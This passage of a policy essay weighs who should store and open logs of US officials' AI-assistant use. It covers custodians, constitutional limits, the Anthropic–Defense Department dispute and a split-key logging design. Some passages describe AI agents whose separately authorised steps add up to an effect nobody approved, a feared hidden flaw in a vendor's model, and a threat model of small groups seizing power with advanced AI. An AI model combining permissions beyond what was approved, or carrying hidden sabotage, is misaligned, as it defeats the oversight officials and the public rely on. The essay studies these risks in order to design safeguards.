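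The public trace could alert the director. If an agency normally has no openings and one appears in the week after Moreno complains, the director can guess why. Publishing the hashes for the whole government together, in monthly batches, would make this harder to guess. The proof shows only that someone approved the access and that it stayed within the order, not that the reason was good. The proof also doesn't cover anyone who reads the prompts some other way, such as through an exported copy at a security centre.

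### What federal security standards already require

US agencies already have to follow simpler rules with similar aims. AC-5, a control in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security measures for federal systems, SP 800-53, requires agencies to decide which duties to split between different people and to set access rights to match. Under NIST's guidance, for example, staff who manage access to a system shouldn't also manage its audit functions.

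Another measure, AU-9, requires agencies to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert designated staff when they detect any of these. Stronger versions include storing the log on a separate system, protecting it with cryptography, and requiring two people to approve actions such as deletion. Agencies must use separate storage and cryptography for systems where a failure would cause the most serious harm, and may use them elsewhere.

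These rules would probably prevent the administrator from secretly editing Moreno's entry. They do much less to stop the director from reading it, because the agency decides who is authorised. The agency can also have different people manage access and the audit log but make both report to the director, so that neither is independent.

AI agents make the separation harder to maintain. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that software accounts outnumber human accounts by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations. The paper also warns that a series of individually authorised steps can have a combined effect that nobody approved. If an agent has permission to read the log to fix faults, and also takes requests from the director, the director could ask it what the analysts are worried about without opening the log.

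## Who should hold the log and decide when it is opened?

No single body is well placed to store a log of officials' AI use, read the entries and decide who may open it. In the United States, the bodies with the strongest legal claim to control executive records answer to people the log might expose, while the bodies that the president can't dismiss have the weakest claim. Dividing the work would be safer. The agency would store the text, outside bodies would hold evidence of what was logged, and nobody could read an entry without someone else's approval.

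### The possible custodians

| Custodian | Independence | Competence | Security | Constitutional footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Very low | Knows the systems and the staff | No extra copy to steal | Strong |
| GSA, as a central service agency | Separate from other agencies, not from the president | Already runs USAi | One break-in could expose many agencies | Strong |
| Inspectors general | Fairly high, but the president can remove them | Good investigators, with few engineers | A separate copy for each agency | Strong for reading logs, weaker for running them |
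| National Archives | Separate from other agencies, not from the president | Preserves records, doesn't investigate | A large target if it holds readable text | Strong for agencies, disputed for the president |
| GAO | High | Audits the whole executive branch | A large target if it holds readable text | Strong for auditing, weak for controlling access |
| Court | Very high | Good at judging reasons for a search, not at running databases | Low risk if it holds only its own orders | Strong for approving searches, doubtful for storage |
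| Independent commission | Uncertain, because the president may be able to dismiss its members | Would have to hire experts | Depends on what it stores | Uncertain |
| AI vendor | Depends on the government for business | Knows the model, not the office | Adds a copy outside government | Rests on a contract |

The agency has the best practical claim to hold the log, because its staff know which accounts belong to software and what "default instructions, version 12" contained. But if Moreno's agency alone controls access, the director may be able to get the question about the March figures just by asking a subordinate. Moving the log to GSA would prevent that, but the White House could still get access. GSA would also be both running the AI service and holding the evidence of how people use it.

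Inspectors general can already demand the log, but they shouldn't have to run it. The Inspector General Act bars agencies from handing their operating responsibilities to an IG, who would otherwise be auditing their own office's work. Keeping a copy for an inquiry is different from running a logging service every day.

The National Archives has experience preserving records that other people created. But it is part of the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed its head, Colleen Shogan, in February 2025. Its guidance also lets agencies delete most prompts, so Congress would have to give it the job of holding the log and the money to do it.

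Judges are the hardest of these officials to dismiss, and they often decide whether someone has a good enough reason to search. Britain uses them in this narrower role. Its "double lock", set out in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, requires a minister who wants to intercept someone's messages to get a judicial commissioner's approval. In urgent cases, the approval can come afterwards.

### How far can Congress go?

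The main legal objection to an outside custodian is that Congress can't put executive records, or power over them, beyond the president's control. The objection is much weaker for an agency than for the White House. Even in its opinion against the Presidential Records Act, the Office of Legal Counsel distinguished the presidency, which Congress did not create and can't abolish, from agencies, which Congress creates by statute and has power to regulate. A law covering the logs of Moreno's agency could therefore survive the objection, though a law covering the president's own chats might not.

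Opponents of the opinion think Congress has broader power. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Letter to OLC* (2026) cites *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can regulate "material generated in the executive branch". But the former president's papers in that case stayed with an executive official. The National Archives is therefore a safer choice than GAO to hold a second copy of the log, because it is in the executive branch and GAO is not.

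GAO can audit a log and could probably keep a copy for that purpose, but a law that let GAO veto an agency's searches of its own records would be open to challenge under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down the part of a law that let GAO's head determine budget cuts, because only Congress can remove that official.

*Trump v. Slaughter* could limit how far the members of a new commission are protected from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that only approved searches of government logs would not act against private parties, so its members might still have some protection. The administration could reply that deciding what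 managers may read is part of running the executive branch.

The Court didn't fully define executive power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices may lack such power, but his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve. A commission that held the log wouldn't closely resemble either.

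Congress could instead make dismissals less useful to the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, for a commission to act. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to approve a search that managers have requested. If the president dismissed the two members from the other party, nobody could lawfully approve such a search until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. An IG's access shouldn't depend on the same vote, because the dismissals would then block the IG's inquiries too.

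### What an AI company can see

The company that built the model might serve as an outside check on how officials use it, but how much the company can see depends on who runs the model. In the standard commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, automatic safeguards can detect uses that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene.

Anthropic has much less access to Claude Gov, the version for national security users. It can't read the Defense Department's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov's monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. Anthropic can't change a model or shut it down after delivering it. The company also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*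 (2026).

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means to enforce them. If officials had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have had to find out from someone else. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often require vendors to retain no data.

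### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

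Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The same day, GSA announced it was suspending Claude on USAi, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it, and FHFA's director said the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. In September, a Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. On 13 October, Anthropic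 asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

The rulings differ partly because a company has different powers before and after delivery. The California judge relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access a model the department already has. Katsas focused on the model's design, which the company controls until delivery. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but a test could miss a hidden flaw.

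Anthropic checked the government in one way that a log can't, by refusing terms in advance and so making the disagreement public. It couldn't verify whether officials complied with its own terms, and it was easy to replace. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

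Asking questions was also risky. In a comment to another contractor, an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The department gave this as one of its reasons for the designation, although Anthropic's chief executive had told the department that the company had no objection. A vendor that read officials' prompts and reported an abuse to Congress would be taking a much bigger risk.

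The government's position is partly persuasive because Anthropic is not elected. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. But audit access doesn't give anyone a veto over military operations. A vendor could help an auditor by reporting how many requests it processed each day, without controlling the system or reading any text.

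### Rules for opening the log

Whoever holds the log, the rules should list the events that justify opening it, such as a suspected unlawful order, a break-in, a court's demand for evidence or the release of information protected by statute. "Security" and "compliance" are too broad to count as reasons. Each request to open the log should state the reason, the office, the dates and the search terms. Staff may start pasting the same reason into every request, so someone has to compare a sample of the stated reasons with what investigators actually searched for.

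Two bodies should approve each search, at least one of them outside the requester's chain of command. Every search, including one by an AI agent, should create an entry in a second log that the searchers can't edit. If Attorney General Pam Bondi's department had followed these rules, someone outside it would have had to approve the list of files that Pramila Jayapal opened, and the reason would be on record.

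Managers shouldn't be able to use an entry in a personnel decision until an outside reviewer has confirmed that the search was lawful and the official has had a chance to respond. This rule would stop a formal dismissal more reliably than a quiet transfer to duller work. The second log could also help with such transfers. US whistleblower law lets employees link a punishment to a disclosure by showing that the manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. That knowledge is often hard to prove, but a record that the director had searched for Moreno's name would be strong evidence of it.

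Political appointees need the same logging as career staff. Otherwise the log would contain Moreno's question but not a request from the director to rewrite the report. Even under the same rules, senior officials' requests may not appear under their names, because they can ask an aide to type or use a personal account. Publishing the number of entries by rank would at least show if a deputy secretary's office had apparently never used the assistant.

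The hardest rule to set is how long to keep the text. Inspectors need it for longer than USAi's 30 days, but every extra month gives a hostile manager more to search. The record of searches can be kept for years, because it protects the people whose entries were opened.

### How Estonia tells people who looked

Estonia lets residents see who has used their data. Government databases exchange information through a shared system called X-Road, which signs and timestamps each message. A resident can sign in to the state portal with a digital identity and open the data tracker. For each connected database, it shows which institution used the resident's data, when and for what purpose. Patients can also see who has opened their medical records.

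Someone who doesn't recognise the reason for a query about them can ask the institution to explain it or complain to the data protection authority. This gives the country far more potential auditors than any inspectorate could employ, and each knows whether they had a reason to deal with the institution that made the query.

The tracker doesn't cover every database and can leave out queries made for criminal investigations, so residents may not see the queries they would most want to know about. It also depends on people checking it.

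An AI log would need a slightly different notice. A message to Moreno might say that the inspector general had opened the office's entries from 5 to 19 November to examine a report to Congress. Officials should receive these notices automatically, because few would think to check. A notice could be delayed if it would warn a suspect. US wiretap law already allows such delays. It generally requires notice within 90 days after the interception ends, unless a judge postpones it.

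Officials' prompts can also contain information about members of the public, the people Estonia's system is designed to inform. But notifying everyone mentioned in an opened entry could reveal more than the search did. It would make more sense to automatically notify the official who wrote the prompt, and to tell a member of the public when investigators use the entry in a decision about them.

### Proposals from Forethought and the Institute for Law & AI

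Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and classify them as federal records. It also proposes software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to a court or congressional committee, and more capacity for GAO to audit national security systems.

The proposal on federal records would make it harder for an agency to delete evidence. On its own, it could also make officials easier to control, because it would preserve Moreno's question without restricting who could search for it. Automatic reports would prevent an agency from suppressing a warning by refusing to open the log. But whoever defined "suspicious" would have a lot of power, and a definition that covered officials' questions as well as AI behaviour could flag Moreno.

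Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with the more extreme danger that a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power. It recommends that AI developers tell trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what, and with how much computing power, especially in military settings. These outsiders would include legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. The public would get a redacted version, and the auditors would check that the redactions were justified. Sharing ordinary logs with every major party would also help, because a committee chair from the president's party may not want to pursue an abuse.

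*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), from the research organisation the Institute for Law & AI, proposes involving Congress earlier. Most advanced AI would be banned from certain sensitive government functions unless Congress approved the particular system. O'Keefe's main candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its users and its permitted purposes. Congress could add reporting duties, an expiry date or a rule that breaking the conditions cancels the approval.

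Moreno's chat assistant probably wouldn't need approval under this plan. Software that searched all officials' prompts to find leakers might need it, if Congress counted that as criminal investigation or domestic intelligence. Congress could then allow the software to be used only with a particular custodian and a log of searches, which would be easier than regulating every chatbot in government.

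O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is gridlocked and polarised, and that giving it this job could weaken the government's ability to act. But he argues that relying on the executive branch's good faith would be worse, and proposes a new congressional office with separate majority and minority experts. The office would also give Congress technical advice independent of bodies such as USAi.

O'Keefe and two co-authors have also asked, as research questions, whether an AI system could audit government AI without revealing secrets and whether it could send committees real-time updates. An AI auditor might help with classified logs, but the committee would still have to trust whoever configured it.

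### Cost, secrecy and delay

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost. An agency whose staff produce 100 million tokens of prompts and responses a day would add roughly 400 megabytes of text daily, or about 50 gigabytes over six months of working days, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Uploaded files could take far more space. Staff time could cost more than storage. If the agency received 1,000 search requests a year and two reviewers each spent three hours on every request, the work would take 6,000 hours, or between three and four full-time jobs.

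Secrecy is a more serious objection. Military and intelligence logs can reveal sources and plans, so only people with security clearances could approve searches or act as auditors. Judges may also be reluctant to interfere, and might approve almost any request that cited national security. When the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued, it was wary of "judicial management" of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

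Waiting for two approvals could be dangerous during a live break-in. Security staff could start with metadata, which is often enough to find a compromised account. In an emergency they could also open text, if an outside body reviewed the decision within two days. Forethought accepts that oversight rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that this is a real disadvantage when foreign rivals don't have the same rules. But officials using an office assistant can keep working while somebody reviews a request to read their prompts.

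### A complete design

The design below is for an ordinary US agency. It would need a statute, partly because it would limit an inspector general's current right to demand log entries on their own authority.

| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| What the agency logs | Prompts, responses and administrators' settings, for appointees and career staff alike |
| Where the text is | Encrypted at the agency, with an encrypted second copy at the National Archives |
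| Who can decrypt it | Any two of the agency, the Archives and the inspector general, who each hold part of the key |
| Outside evidence | GAO receives a daily fingerprint of the log and the number of entries |
| Retention | 180 days for text, seven years for the log of searches |
| Freezing entries | An IG or GAO can stop deletion at once, without reading anything |
| Searches by an inspector general | The IG and an IG from another agency must approve |
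| Searches for managers | The IG and a federal judge must approve, and only investigators see the results |
| Emergencies | Security staff may open text with the IG's help; a judge reviews this within two days |
| Notice | Within 90 days, unless a judge postpones it |
| Use against an employee | Only after outside review and a chance to respond |

The text is frozen before a search is approved because freezing it reveals none of its contents. An agency that objected to the search could then delay the inquiry, but the text would not expire in the meantime.

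### An inspector looks for an unlawful instruction

Suppose Moreno complains about the order on 26 November, two weeks after asking the assistant about it. The inspector general freezes the office's entries the same day, even though their text would be kept until 11 May 2027 anyway. An inspector general from another agency approves a search of two weeks of entries about the report, which turns up Moreno's question, the reference to the director's email, and the instruction for the assistant to send legal questions to the agency's own lawyers.

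The director couldn't stop the search by withholding the agency's part of the key, because the inspector general and the Archives could open the copy without it. If the president removed the inspector general the next day, the entries would stay frozen and the other inspector general would know that an inquiry had begun, but an acting replacement could still drop the inquiry.

The design would fail if Moreno had used a personal phone, if nobody had mentioned the order to the assistant, or if everyone had stayed silent until after 11 May. A longer retention period would fix the last problem but would leave more text for managers to misuse.

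### A minister looks for a leaker

Suppose a newspaper reports that the March figures are missing, and the U.S. cabinet secretary in charge wants to know who told the reporter. To have the log opened, the secretary would have to name a statute that protects the leaked information. If the law required the figures to appear in the report, there might be no such statute, and revealing their removal could be protected whistleblowing. In that case, the judge should refuse to open the log.

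If the leak involved classified plans, the judge and the inspector general could approve a search for anyone who had pasted part of them into the assistant. Investigators would see the matches, but the secretary would receive only the outcome. Some matches would be officials who had used the plans for ordinary work, so investigators would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

The secretary might be able to avoid these rules by getting copies of the prompts from insider-threat software or a security centre, so the statute would have to cover those copies too. The secretary could also claim that embarrassing information is classified, and a judge who is reluctant to question that claim might approve the search.

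### An administrator deletes entries

If an administrator deleted or edited Moreno's entry in the agency's log, the Archives would still have a copy of the original. The next consistency check would show that the agency's log no longer matched the fingerprint GAO had saved.

The design would detect a pause in logging less reliably, because GAO would see only that the log didn't match the vendor's count of requests. The administrator could also blame a system failure, so a mismatch should trigger an investigation rather than count as proof of guilt.

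An administrator who sent some requests to a different model without logging them might leave no mismatch. Auditors would have to check the agency's contracts and network traffic for AI services that the log doesn't cover.

### A new government changes the rules

If the design existed only in an OMB memo, a new administration could replace it in a day. Changing a statute would require an act of Congress, but a president whose party controlled both chambers might get one. A rule that new access powers apply only to prompts recorded after the powers are granted would help a little, although the same Congress could repeal it.

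The government might also declare the statute unconstitutional, as the Justice Department did with the Presidential Records Act. Presidents had previously followed that Act without serious objection, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*. The Congressional Research Service says the department's opinions don't bind courts or Congress. A judge has since ordered White House staff to comply with the Act.

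A court order can still arrive too late. Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of President Trump's social media post in February 2026, and the first injunction came 27 days later. Opening a log is harder to reverse than dropping a chatbot, because officials would still know what they had read. The Anthropic episode suggests that if the president ordered agencies to open their AI logs, many would obey before a judge ruled.

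Dividing the key would offer little protection here, because all three holders are in the executive branch and the president could replace officials who refused. Giving part of the key to a court or GAO and requiring its consent would protect the log better, but it would also strengthen the constitutional objection. If the daily fingerprints stopped arriving, GAO would probably learn that something was wrong and could tell Congress, but it couldn't prevent the search.

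The retention limit would constrain a new government more. A government that took office on 20 January 2029 would inherit prompts going back only to 24 July 2028, apart from frozen entries. It could read the remaining text and stop further deletions on its first day, but neither it nor the inspector general could read anything the agency had already deleted.
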